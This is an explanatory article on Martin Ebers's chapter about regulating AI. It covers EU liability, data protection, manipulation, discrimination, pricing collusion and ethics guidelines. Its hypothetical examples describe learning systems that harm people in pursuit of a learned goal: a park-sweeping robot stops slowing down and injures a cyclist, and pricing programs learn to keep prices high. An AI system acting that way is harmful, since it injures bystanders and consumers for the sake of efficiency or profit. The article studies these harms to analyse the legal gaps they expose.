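# Martin Ebers's chapter "Regulating AI and Robotics: Ethical and Legal Challenges"

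## What is the chapter, and which features of AI does it say trouble the law?

*Regulating AI and Robotics: Ethical and Legal Challenges* is a book chapter by Martin Ebers, a scholar of private law and IT law. It surveys the problems that self-learning algorithms (programs that work out their own rules from examples) pose for the law, and how governments and international bodies have tried to respond. The chapter is on pages 37 to 99 of *Algorithms and Law*, a collection Ebers edited with Susana Navas, a professor of private law in Barcelona. Cambridge University Press published it online on 4 July 2020, nine months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

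At the time, Ebers was associate professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia and a permanent fellow of the Humboldt University of Berlin. According to the contributors' notes in Ebers and Navas's *Algorithms and Law*, he came to AI from European private and consumer law, and in 2017 he co-founded the Robotics & AI Law Society (RAILS) and became its president. RAILS sees itself as a pioneer, not an obstacle, and wants a legal framework that supports technical development while preventing discrimination and protecting democratic principles. Ebers's chapter reflects a similar outlook, ending with a plea for innovation-friendly regulation.

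Ebers's chapter is the second of ten in the book and serves as the general legal introduction. It follows a history of robotics and AI by two engineers, and the later chapters each cover a single legal field, such as liability for robots, algorithmic trading or copyright.

Ebers (2019) dates the draft of *Regulating AI and Robotics* 17 April 2019, more than a year before the chapter was published, and he posted the 51 pages to SSRN, an online repository for research papers, that June. According to its abstract, the chapter aims to outline the most urgent ethical and legal issues that self-learning algorithms raise and to give an overview of the main international and European initiatives on AI ethics and regulation. Ebers expressly declines to offer "definitive answers". He argues that policy makers should refrain from rash solutions and first get a more precise inventory of the concrete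 problems, so that later rules can rest on evidence.

The chapter is not entirely neutral about what to do. In the preface, Ebers and Navas say it takes the view that policy makers should avoid premature regulation that holds back innovation. But most of its pages are spent on the inventory. The longest part, about thirteen pages, covers manipulation of citizens, consumers and markets, and discrimination against them. Data protection and access to data take up about nine pages, and liability and insurance about five.

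### The law before the AI Act

A few months later, Ebers and Marta Cantero Gamito, a colleague at Tartu, wrote the introduction to a different collection, *Algorithmic Governance and Governance of Algorithms*. Cantero Gamito and Ebers (2020) reported that no country or supranational organisation had legislation that explicitly dealt with the problematic characteristics of algorithmic systems in general.

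Legislators had made rules for particular machines and uses. Most US states had laws or executive orders on self-driving vehicles. A federal bill, the Self Drive Act, passed the House of Representatives in 2017 but never reached the Senate floor. The EU's 2018 civil aviation regulation covered the registration and certification of drones and the conduct of their operators, but did not directly settle who pays when a drone injures someone. High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, had its own rules. Canada had a directive on automated decision-making, the use of an algorithm to make or prepare a decision about a person. In France, a 2016 statute gave people the right to learn the main characteristics of a system that the state had used to make a decision about them. European data protection and consumer law contained a few more rules.

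Besides these special rules, ordinary law also applied to AI, from human rights to product safety and competition law. But legislators had not written it with AI in mind, and Cantero Gamito and Ebers thought it was hard to judge how well it would work for AI. Ebers and Navas said the same in their preface.

All of this is binding law, made up of statutes, regulations and court-made rules whose breach has legal consequences. Alongside it had grown a large body of soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and codes that state how to behave but can't be enforced in court on their own. In early April 2019, for example, shortly before Ebers dated his draft, an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Disregarding those guidelines does not in itself break the law, whereas a company that disregards the General Data Protection Regulation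 (GDPR), the EU's data protection statute, risks a fine. A guideline can gain legal force if a contract or statute refers to it.

### Four features

Ebers begins his legal analysis with the technology, then turns to the branches of law. This order makes sense because the same technical property can cause trouble in a contract dispute, an accident claim and a complaint against a public authority. The headings in Ebers and Navas list four such properties: complexity and connectivity, the move from causation to correlation, autonomy, and algorithms as black boxes.

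**Complexity and connectivity.** A smart product usually combines sensors, mechanical parts, software and data, often from different firms, and it keeps exchanging data with other devices and remote servers after it is sold. Because the parts interact, the product can fail even if each part works when tested alone. Some of the parts are also outside the product, so an update can change its behaviour overnight.

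This makes it harder for an injured person to take the first step, finding the responsible party. For example, a heating system might have a thermostat from one firm, weather forecasts from a second and control software that a third updated the night before a hard frost. If the pipes burst, each firm can plausibly blame the other two, and the householder cannot see any of their records. Lawyers call this the "many hands" problem, as does Ebers (2021) in *Liability For Artificial Intelligence And EU Consumer Law*.

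A household that builds its own system out of devices and subscriptions may have no final manufacturer to sue. Cars have long had hundreds of suppliers too, but a final manufacturer puts the parts together and is responsible for the result.

**From causation to correlation.** A learning system searches its data for features that tend to occur with a given outcome. It estimates P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y among cases with feature X. A causal claim concerns the probability of Y if somebody were to bring X about, which statisticians write as P(Y | do(X)). These probabilities can differ greatly. People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than other people, but confiscating the lighters would not prevent the disease, because smoking accounts for both. A system that only has to predict who will get lung cancer can still use lighter-carrying as a predictor.

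In *Causal AI*, an essay on tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligently injuring someone), Wagner (2024) calls it a long-standing statistical axiom that nobody can infer causation from the correlation of variables in a dataset. To infer causation, a researcher needs further support, such as a controlled experiment or well-founded assumptions about how the variables are related.

Relying on correlations makes it hard to give the reasons the law requires. A court or public authority that decides against someone normally has to explain the decision by linking facts about that person to a rule. Suppose a welfare office uses a system to select claims for fraud investigation, and the system has found more fraud among people who file their forms after midnight. The finding may be statistically accurate, but it is a very poor reason to investigate a particular night nurse, who did file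 after midnight and so can hardly rebut it. Correlations can also lead to indirect discrimination, for example when a postcode stands in for ethnic origin.

How serious this is depends on the decision. Motor insurers have long charged young drivers more based on group statistics, and many legal systems tolerate it. The problem is most serious where the law promises to judge people on their own conduct. This feature may also prove less permanent than the other three. Wagner argues that causal AI, which can extract causal relations from data, is within reach and could cause a conceptual revolution in the law.

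**Autonomy** here means a system's capacity to act in ways its maker did not fix in advance, without a person directing each step. It comes in degrees and has nothing to do with free will. Older "expert systems" followed rules that specialists wrote, so an engineer could in principle trace any output to a rule and its author. The developers of a learning system choose the training examples and the goal, and the system derives its behaviour from those. Some products stop learning before they reach the customer, but others keep adapting in use. Ebers points out in the 2021 article that nobody can determine the performance and quality of these adaptive products at a single point in time.

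In most legal systems, a person who causes damage is at fault only if a careful person in the same position would have foreseen and avoided it. As another illustration, a delivery robot might learn from experience that cutting across a driveway saves forty seconds, and one morning knock over a child there. The robot took this shortcut without the maker programming it or the operator ordering it. If both took all reasonable precautions, a fault-based claim may fail against both, leaving the child's family with a liability gap.

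Autonomy narrows the reach of fault, though, without eliminating it. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events, and anyone who sends a heavy machine along a pavement can foresee that it might hit somebody. Ebers himself holds that those who use AI still have duties to select, operate, monitor and maintain it properly.

Cantero Gamito and Ebers use the term "black box" for systems where an observer can see the input and output but doesn't understand exactly what happens in between. This opacity has at least two causes. Sometimes a company understands its algorithm well enough but keeps it as a trade secret, in which case a judge with the right powers can order the company to disclose it. Large learning systems may remain opaque even after disclosure, because millions or billions of numbers jointly produce the output and none of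 them corresponds to a reason.

A breach of the law is hard to prove when no one can see how the software reached its decision. For example, a job applicant may suspect that an employer's screening software marks women down. The law forbids this, and it is clear whom to sue, but the applicant sees only a rejection, and even the employer may be unable to explain it. Public authorities face the same problem. Cantero Gamito and Ebers note that enforcers as well as affected persons may lack the means to verify how an algorithm reached a decision and whether it respected the rules. An investigator can test the software without looking inside it, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. But this takes money and access to the system, which a rejected applicant usually lacks.

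Human minds are black boxes too, and a prejudiced personnel manager won't admit the prejudice either. But a court can at least question the manager, and one manager decides a limited number of cases. Cantero Gamito and Ebers stress that a single program may decide tens of thousands of cases or more, and repeats its error in all of them.

The features cause the most trouble in combination. Testers could come to understand an opaque system quite well if it never changed, and an adaptive system would worry lawyers less if people could inspect its workings. The list of four is not definitive, since in the October 2020 introduction Cantero Gamito and Ebers name opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partially autonomous behaviour, but omit correlation.

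### Replacing people, and danger from machines

Before turning to individual fields of law, Ebers asks to what extent machines should replace humans, and briefly discusses brain–computer interfaces (devices that link the nervous system to a computer) and human enhancement. The question of replacement was already practical. Cantero Gamito and Ebers describe tax offices that used algorithms to predict fraud and choose returns for human review, and American courts that used them to estimate whether an accused person would offend again on parole. In many such cases the machine only prepares the decision and an official signs it, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the official still decides anything.

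The next section covers safety and security. Ebers gives about a page to its first topic, headed "Superintelligence As a Safety Risk?" Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people in practically every intellectual task. The worry goes well beyond ordinary product safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes a fundamental fear that these technologies may end the era of human control on Earth.

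Ebers then separates current safety risks, where a system does harm that nobody intended, from security risks, where someone uses AI maliciously. A surgical robot that misreads its sensors is a safety risk, while a fraud that imitates a relative's voice is a security risk. The law needs different tools for the two, since testing and product standards help against accidents but fraud is a matter for criminal law and the police.

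### A return to ordinary law

*Martin Ebers and Susana Navas (eds) Algorithms and Law*, de Elizalde's (2022) review of the book in the journal *Prometheus*, placed it in a wider change of mood among lawyers. He wrote that law normally moves like a tanker, but AI had made it behave like a dinghy in a hurricane. As evidence, he cited a 2017 European Parliament instrument that referred to Frankenstein and the Golem of Prague, and a debate over whether robots should have an "electronic personality" so that they could bear liability. Others had wanted ethical rules instead of regulation, or an entirely new legal framework. By 2022, he wrote, traditional legal thinking had become mainstream again, and lawyers increasingly assumed that the law was fit to deal with AI, "though with changes". He called the book an important milestone in this direction.

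Ebers's chapter partly supports that reading. One of its last sections covers instruments for modernising the current legal framework, which implies that the framework is worth keeping. But "though with changes" could cover a wide range of changes. When the review appeared in March 2022, EU legislators had been considering the Commission's proposal for a separate law on AI for eleven months.

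## Which gaps does it find in liability, data protection and consumer law?

Someone injured by a machine can usually claim against its producer or whoever was using it. In the EU, claims against producers have been based since 1985 on the Product Liability Directive. It imposes strict liability, which means a producer must pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was at fault. Claims against users depend on each country's law and usually require fault. Ebers's chapter has a section on revising the directive, and he explained the directive's weaknesses in more detail a year later in *Liability For Artificial Intelligence And EU Consumer Law*.

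### A robot hits a cyclist

Suppose a contractor buys a robot that sweeps leaves off the paths in a park. At first it slows down whenever it detects a person. But it keeps learning how to finish its round sooner, and because people on foot step aside when it approaches, over some months it learns not to slow down. It then hits a cyclist, breaking her collarbone and damaging her €400 bicycle beyond repair.

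Under the 1985 Directive, the cyclist would have to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between the two. She could easily prove the damage, but she would get nothing for the bicycle because the directive excluded the first €500 of property damage.

The defect is harder to establish. A product was defective if it lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect. That standard is clear for a toaster that catches fire, but less clear for a sweeping robot that hits a cyclist. The cyclist might be entitled to expect fewer accidents than a human driver would cause, or no more than the best rival robot would. Ebers warned in a 2021 article that consumers and courts find it increasingly difficult to establish the expected level of safety for AI. The court also had to consider what people could expect when the producer put the robot into circulation, and at that time it still slowed down.

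To prove the causal link, she would have to show that the learned habit caused the crash, and not a dirty sensor or her own speed. The best evidence is probably in logs on the producer's servers, which the 1985 Directive gave her no right to see. Even with the logs, an expert might not be able to say why the robot drove on. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case, the EU Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence. But a cyclist who knows only that a robot hit her has little such evidence.

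Her claim might have failed even earlier if the fault lay in a navigation program that the contractor had downloaded separately, because it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The directive also did not cover services such as remote data analysis.

The producer could also defend itself by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the robot went into circulation, or that nobody could have discovered it given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states could exclude the second defence, called the development risks defence. The producer of a learning robot could combine the two, arguing that the dangerous behaviour arose after the sale and that nobody could have predicted it. The cyclist's best reply is that the defect was there from the start, because a careful designer would have fixed a safe speed near people that learning could not change.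 That is a good argument, but to prove it she needs an expert to examine a design she has never seen. A companion chapter, Navas's *Robot Machines and Civil Liability* (2020), also finds the 1985 Directive inadequate for damage caused by robots.

The contractor is the only person left to sue, but a claim based on fault fails if he took proper care. Most countries have some strict liability for particular dangers, such as animals, but Ebers reported in a 2021 article that it was unclear everywhere whether courts could extend those rules to AI.

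### Should the robot itself pay?

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Among other solutions, it asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots "in the long run". The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become electronic persons, responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. Ebers discusses legal status in about a page. Parliament also wanted an EU register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI, as Cantero Gamito and Ebers recount.

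The law could treat a robot as a legal person, as it already treats companies, without assuming that it has feelings. The cyclist could then sue the robot without having to work out which of several firms had made the mistake. But the robot could pay compensation only if somebody provided the money.

Wagner (2018), in *Robot Liability*, objected that electronic persons would shift the cost of accidents from the manufacturers who design the algorithms to users. In the park, the contractor would pay for the robot's insurance although he cannot change how it learns. Insurers would presumably charge more for dangerous models, so manufacturers would still face some pressure to make robots safer, but less directly than if they paid victims themselves. Wagner thought electronic persons might be useful if customers one day buy hardware and software separately and combine them, because victims could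 claim from the robot's insurer and leave it to pursue the responsible firm. He advised policy makers to concentrate on product liability until customers do this on a significant scale.

Tomás García-Micó, writing about surgical robots in the collection that Cantero Gamito and Ebers edited, also found legal personality unnecessary and inadequate. He preferred compulsory insurance for producers, which would compensate victims without creating a new kind of legal person. Parliament also came to see legal personality for AI systems as unnecessary, and said so in another resolution, on liability for AI, in October 2020. The EU has never introduced such personality.

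### The same accident under the new directive

EU legislators instead rewrote product liability law in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 Directive. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It would therefore cover the robot if it first went on sale in 2027.

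Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or over a network, unless it is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU* highlights a recital that treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The cyclist can therefore sue the maker of the navigation program as well as the maker of the robot.

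When deciding whether the robot is defective, the court must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by showing that the defect arose later, if it came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The development risks defence is still available, but it now depends on what was knowable throughout the period of control, not just on the day of sale.

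*All Agents Created Equal?*, an article on how the law treats different kinds of AI, gives reasons to doubt that this settles the matter. It argues that the new directive assumes most systems do not evolve in the user's hands. A manufacturer whose robot learns entirely offline might claim to have lost control of it. But a recital provides that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give the recital.

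The biggest change for the cyclist concerns evidence. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction in normal use or a breach of safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury.

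If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. She may still lose, but no longer just because nobody can explain the robot's decision. She can also recover the €400 for her bicycle, since the €500 threshold no longer applies.

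The change will take years to reach everyone because the 1985 rules still apply to robots already on the market, and a victim can claim under them for up to ten years after the producer put the product into circulation. The new directive also needs national legislation. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, five days before the deadline, that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Without such a law, an injured cyclist in Vienna could not simply invoke the directive against a private company. She could ask the court to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible, or try to claim compensation from the state.

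The new directive does not address the cyclist's claim against the contractor. In September 2022 the Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which a Council of the EU document describes as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. It would have let courts order users as well as providers of high-risk systems to hand over evidence. If the victim proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the cyclist's chances against the contractor still depend on the country she was cycling in.

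Product liability also does not cover purely financial loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the new directive protects people against personal injury, but customers of the bank JPMorgan have to bear any financial losses an AI agent causes them. The withdrawn proposal would have helped in some such cases, if national law allowed a claim. In October 2026 EU lawmakers were arguing over whether to revive AI liability rules, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the issue divided the centrist parties that support the Commission's president.

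### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Some people lose a loan or a job because of software but suffer no injury. The main EU rule for them is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by statute or based on the person's explicit consent.

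Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. On a literal reading, it does not apply if a program scores a loan application and a bank clerk signs the refusal. Cantero Gamito and Ebers concluded that it misses most algorithmic decision-making for this reason. The loan applicant also loses the special right to information about the logic of the decision, because the GDPR attaches that right to fully automated decisions. Some lawyers read the article more broadly. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave argued in 2001, about an earlier version of the rule, that a decision remains automated if the person who formally takes it does not actively assess the computer's result.

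In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice adopted a broad reading in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It had given a rejected loan applicant her score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, even though the bank could not explain it.

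The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person has not objected. Diana Sancho had defended a similar reading in her chapter of *Algorithms and Law*. As Ebers and Navas summarise it, she favoured a non-strict concept of "solely" and called the article a general prohibition.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. The credit agency could not simply give her a complicated formula, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example whether she would have passed with a longer record at the same address. If the agency claims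 trade secrecy, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs her right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

The gap Ebers described is now much smaller, but Article 22 still does not cover a decision in which a clerk really weighs a score against other evidence.

Data protection law also does not settle who owns the data that machines produce, and Ebers contrasts ownership with rights of access. The EU has since chosen access. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain and share the data those products generate, without making anyone the owner of that data.

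### Manipulation

Ebers's heading for this topic lists profiling, targeting, nudging and manipulation, which can be successive steps. For example, a gambling app might record when each customer plays and how much they deposit, and a program might detect that one man deposits most after midnight, following a loss. The app then tests different messages on him, and a "free bonus" works best. After that, it sends him one at 12:30 a.m. whenever he has lost. This can happen without anyone at the company knowing that he has a weakness.

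Companies can use the same insights to set prices and contract terms. Ebers and Navas (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Protection*, point out that consumers usually don't know that a company has personalised what they see. EU law requires traders to disclose that they have personalised a price by automated means, but the customer still doesn't learn whether the price went up or why.

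The main gap is in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It prohibits aggressive practices, but these involve some form of pressure, and a well-timed offer exerts hardly any. It gives special protection to consumers who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, but the gambler may fit none of these categories and be vulnerable only at certain times. In *Liability For Artificial Intelligence And EU Consumer Law*, Ebers agrees with critics who find the categories too narrow and static, because companies can now exploit temporary weaknesses. General contract law helps little either, since the gambler was neither threatened nor mistaken about what he bought. Federico Galli, however, in the collection by Cantero Gamito and Ebers, considered the 2005 directive the most suitable instrument against manipulative advertising, provided that lawyers revise their picture of the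 average consumer.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative practices. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The first ban also requires that the system appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.

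The first ban might help the gambler, since harm can accumulate over many nights. The second probably does not, because a weakness after midnight is not among the vulnerabilities it lists. Neither ban protects a shopper whom an app persuades to buy overpriced shoes. The AI Act therefore covers the worst cases and leaves most everyday manipulation to consumer law and the Digital Services Act's rules against deceptive design on online platforms.

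### Discrimination

A program can discriminate without anyone intending it. If an employer trains it on past hiring decisions that favoured men, the program learns to prefer applicants who resemble those men. Removing the applicants' sex from the data may not help, because career breaks or hobbies can reveal it. Ebers's 2021 article gives an early example from a 1988 report in the *British Medical Journal*. A London medical school used a program that imitated its earlier selection of students and disadvantaged women and applicants with non-European names.

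Scale makes this worse. If an employer considers 100 applicants, half of them women, and a bias lowers the women's chances by two percentage points, on average one woman loses her place. If a program with the same bias sorts 50,000 applicants, 500 women lose theirs. A woman turned down by a prejudiced manager can also apply to another firm, but that won't help if the other firm uses the same software. But scale can also make bias easier to detect, provided the victims can get the figures. A difference of two points among 100 people could easily be chance, whereas among 50,000 it almost certainly isn't.

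EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. But a company can justify the criterion if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and will argue that its program predicts job performance well. The applicant must first present facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although refusing to give any information could count against the employer. Ebers cites his own chapter for the conclusion that neither anti-discrimination law nor data protection law can deal with the problem.

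The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including many used for recruitment and credit scoring, to examine training data for possible bias. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, a new regulation postponed it by 16 months, to December 2027. Until then, rejected applicants mostly have to rely on the law that Ebers found insufficient.

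### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competitors who agree to keep prices high break EU competition law. Pricing software may keep prices high without any agreement, which Ebers treats as a form of market manipulation.

Two petrol stations in a hypothetical small town each earn €1,000 a day if they compete and €1,500 if both charge a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns €2,400 a day until its rival reacts, after which both fall back to €1,000. If the rival checks prices once a week, undercutting brings in an extra €6,300, and almost 13 days of low prices cancel that gain. If pricing software reacts within five minutes, the gain is about €3 and nine minutes of low prices cancel it, so neither station has much reason to cut its price. Programs that learn by trial and error may discover on their own that keeping prices high pays more, even if their owners only told them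 to maximise profit.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that restrict competition. It does not stop a company from observing its rivals and adapting to them independently. Lawyers call this tacit collusion when it keeps prices high. The prohibition still applies when companies coordinate through software. In *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies had been sent a message through an online booking system saying that their discounts would be capped. The EU Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. Two self-learning programs may keep prices high without any such message.

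Thomas (2022) examines whether the concept of a concerted practice could cover cases that would otherwise escape the ban on cartels. A court that stretched the concept too far would risk punishing companies for reacting sensibly to the market. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2026) proposes limits on the design of pricing algorithms, compulsory audits, and liability for the algorithms' developers and users. The AI Act has no specific rule on the problem, so Article 101 remains the main legal tool against it.

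## Why does Ebers hold that ethics guidelines are not enough?

The claims of the cyclist, the gambler and the rejected job applicants all depend on binding law. But while Ebers was working on the chapter, much of what governments and companies wrote about AI was non-binding soft law. Larsson (2020), in *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*, cites a 2019 study that found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. The documents largely shared five ideas, including transparency and fairness, but differed on what the ideas meant and how to put them into practice.

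### The texts he surveyed

Ebers surveys ethics guidelines from the EU, international organisations and industry. The main EU text was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, written by 52 people from universities, civil society organisations and companies such as Google and Bosch. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical, and robust from both a technical and a social perspective. They leave lawfulness mostly to existing law and set out seven requirements for the other two components: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data protection, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. They also include a list of questions that developers can use to check their own systems against the requirements.

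In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These include many of the same principles and add advice to governments, for example on research funding. In December 2018, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had already adopted a charter on the use of AI in courts. One of its principles is that users should stay in control, so a judge should be free to depart from what the software suggests.

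Industry wrote its own ethics codes. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) describes seven principles that Google announced in June 2018 and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded and charities later joined. The engineering society IEEE produced a draft of more than 250 pages and began work on 14 technical standards.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

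Technical robustness and safety, one of the seven requirements, includes accuracy, and the guidelines call a high level of it especially important where a system directly affects human lives. Suppose a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. Out of 10,000 calls, 100 concern a cardiac arrest. On a sensitive setting, the software detects 95 of them and raises 990 false alarms, while on a stricter setting it detects 80 and raises 198 false alarms.

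The share of calls classified correctly is a poor measure of accuracy here, because a program that never raised an alarm would score 99%, higher than either the stricter setting (98%) or the looser one (90%). The company has to decide whether detecting 15 more cardiac arrests is worth 792 more false alarms, or about 53 for each additional arrest detected. The guidelines don't settle this. They also don't specify whether the software has to match an experienced dispatcher or a new one, or how much worse it may perform for callers with a strong accent. The company could choose either setting in good faith and announce that it follows the guidelines.

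### Three objections and a concession

Ebers spends about a page of the chapter on the question of ethics or law. Cantero Gamito and Ebers answer it directly in their October 2020 introduction, where they write that soft law "as such will not suffice".

Ebers's main objection is that guidelines do not bind anyone. If the emergency software misses a cardiac arrest, the patient's family cannot sue over a breach of the guidelines, and no authority can use them to order a different setting. A company can also rewrite its own principles. In 2018, Google published its principles together with a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and it dropped the pledge in February 2025.

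Cantero Gamito and Ebers also find that the principles are often too abstract to give enough guidance, as the emergency software illustrates. And they warn against using ethics to escape regulation, a point they take from Ben Wagner (not the Wagner who wrote about robot liability). In *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), he called ethics "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He describes a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who kept stressing how ethically the company acted, but blamed the British government for a scandal in which DeepMind had obtained the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

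Wagner was also puzzled that the EU wanted to base its guidelines on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already binding, since the Commission could simply call for developers to implement those rights if it cared about them. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, complain that the expert group's draft reduced fundamental rights to principles such as "do good" and "do no harm". Both still want a role for ethics, and they point to British healthcare, where professional ethics and regulation have long reinforced each other.

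Some evidence suggests that industry weakened the EU guidelines. Larsson recounts that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, accused it of "ethics washing". He had worked on a list of prohibited uses, such as autonomous weapons, and said industry representatives and their allies had toned it down.

But the guidelines did not keep the EU from legislating. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and the Act bans the scoring of citizens' social behaviour, another use on Metzinger's list, although it does not apply to military systems. Cantero Gamito and Ebers had already acknowledged that work on guidelines can lay the groundwork for legislation and suggest what it should contain. Several of the seven requirements, including human oversight, robustness and transparency, became binding for high-risk systems. The Act left environmental well-being mostly to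 voluntary codes.

### Is soft law at least faster?

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, accepts most of these objections. He concedes that soft law can make a problem look solved when it isn't, and that the "good guys" comply with it while the "bad guys" do not. But he defends it as a second-best solution, often the only one available at first. AI develops faster than regulators can act, which lawyers call the pacing problem, and its uses fall under many agencies. A professional body can adopt or revise a guideline relatively quickly, and the guideline can apply in any country.

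Marchant also suggests ways around the lack of enforcement. Insurers could refuse to cover companies without a proper risk management programme, as some did with nanotechnology. Research funders and journals could require compliance with a code. These measures would help, but insurance, the best of them, works only where binding law already does, since insurers demand precautions largely because the law makes their customers pay for harm. An insurer has much less reason to worry about a hiring program whose bias no applicant can prove.

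In January 2019 Marchant expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, unless a disaster prompted it. The EU proposed a comprehensive law 27 months later without such a disaster. Still, the law did lag behind the technology (the "pacing problem"). The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and legislators hurriedly added some after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The resulting Act's requirements for emergency-call software won't apply until December 2027, almost nine years after Marchant's article.

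Ebers also worries about hasty legislation, so he is closer to Marchant than his objections suggest. Cantero Gamito and Ebers think a wait-and-see approach suits fast-moving technologies, but that possible violations of fundamental rights call for quicker action.

### Guidelines with legal effects

Another reply is that the choice between ethics and law is false. In Germany, the network Initiative D21 rejected any new regulation of algorithms, while the government's Data Ethics Commission held that ethical principles could not replace regulation. *Emerging Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that both positions wrongly treat ethical and legal rules as entirely separate. It adds that guidelines can have significant legal effects, which the label "ethical" misleadingly hides.

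Under EU consumer law, for example, a company that advertises its commitment to a code of conduct and then breaks it may be misleading its customers, which is unlawful if it influences what they buy. But the commitment has to be firm and verifiable. A bank's promise that an employee will review every rejected loan application could qualify, but a promise to treat applicants fairly probably would not. A court hearing a negligence claim may also consult guidelines to decide what a careful company would have done, and precise guidelines are more useful for this than vague ones.

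This reply therefore weakens the objection that guidelines are not binding, but not the objection that they are too abstract. If guidelines have legal effects, it also matters who writes them and by what procedure, a problem that Cantero Gamito and Ebers did not discuss for guidelines.

### The Code of Practice

That problem became pressing with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that independent experts drafted the code with the help of more than 1,400 stakeholders. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory under the AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess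 and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public.

The Code describes how a provider can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the duties, whether or not they have signed.

Ebers criticized the third draft of the Code in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach*, an April 2025 article for the legal website Verfassungsblog. He expected the EU Court of Justice to treat an approved Code as "part of EU law", because it would shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act. In his view, the drafting therefore needed proper procedural rules but had none. Ten experts coordinated nearly 1,000 stakeholders under great time pressure, without input from the European Parliament or oversight by the member states.

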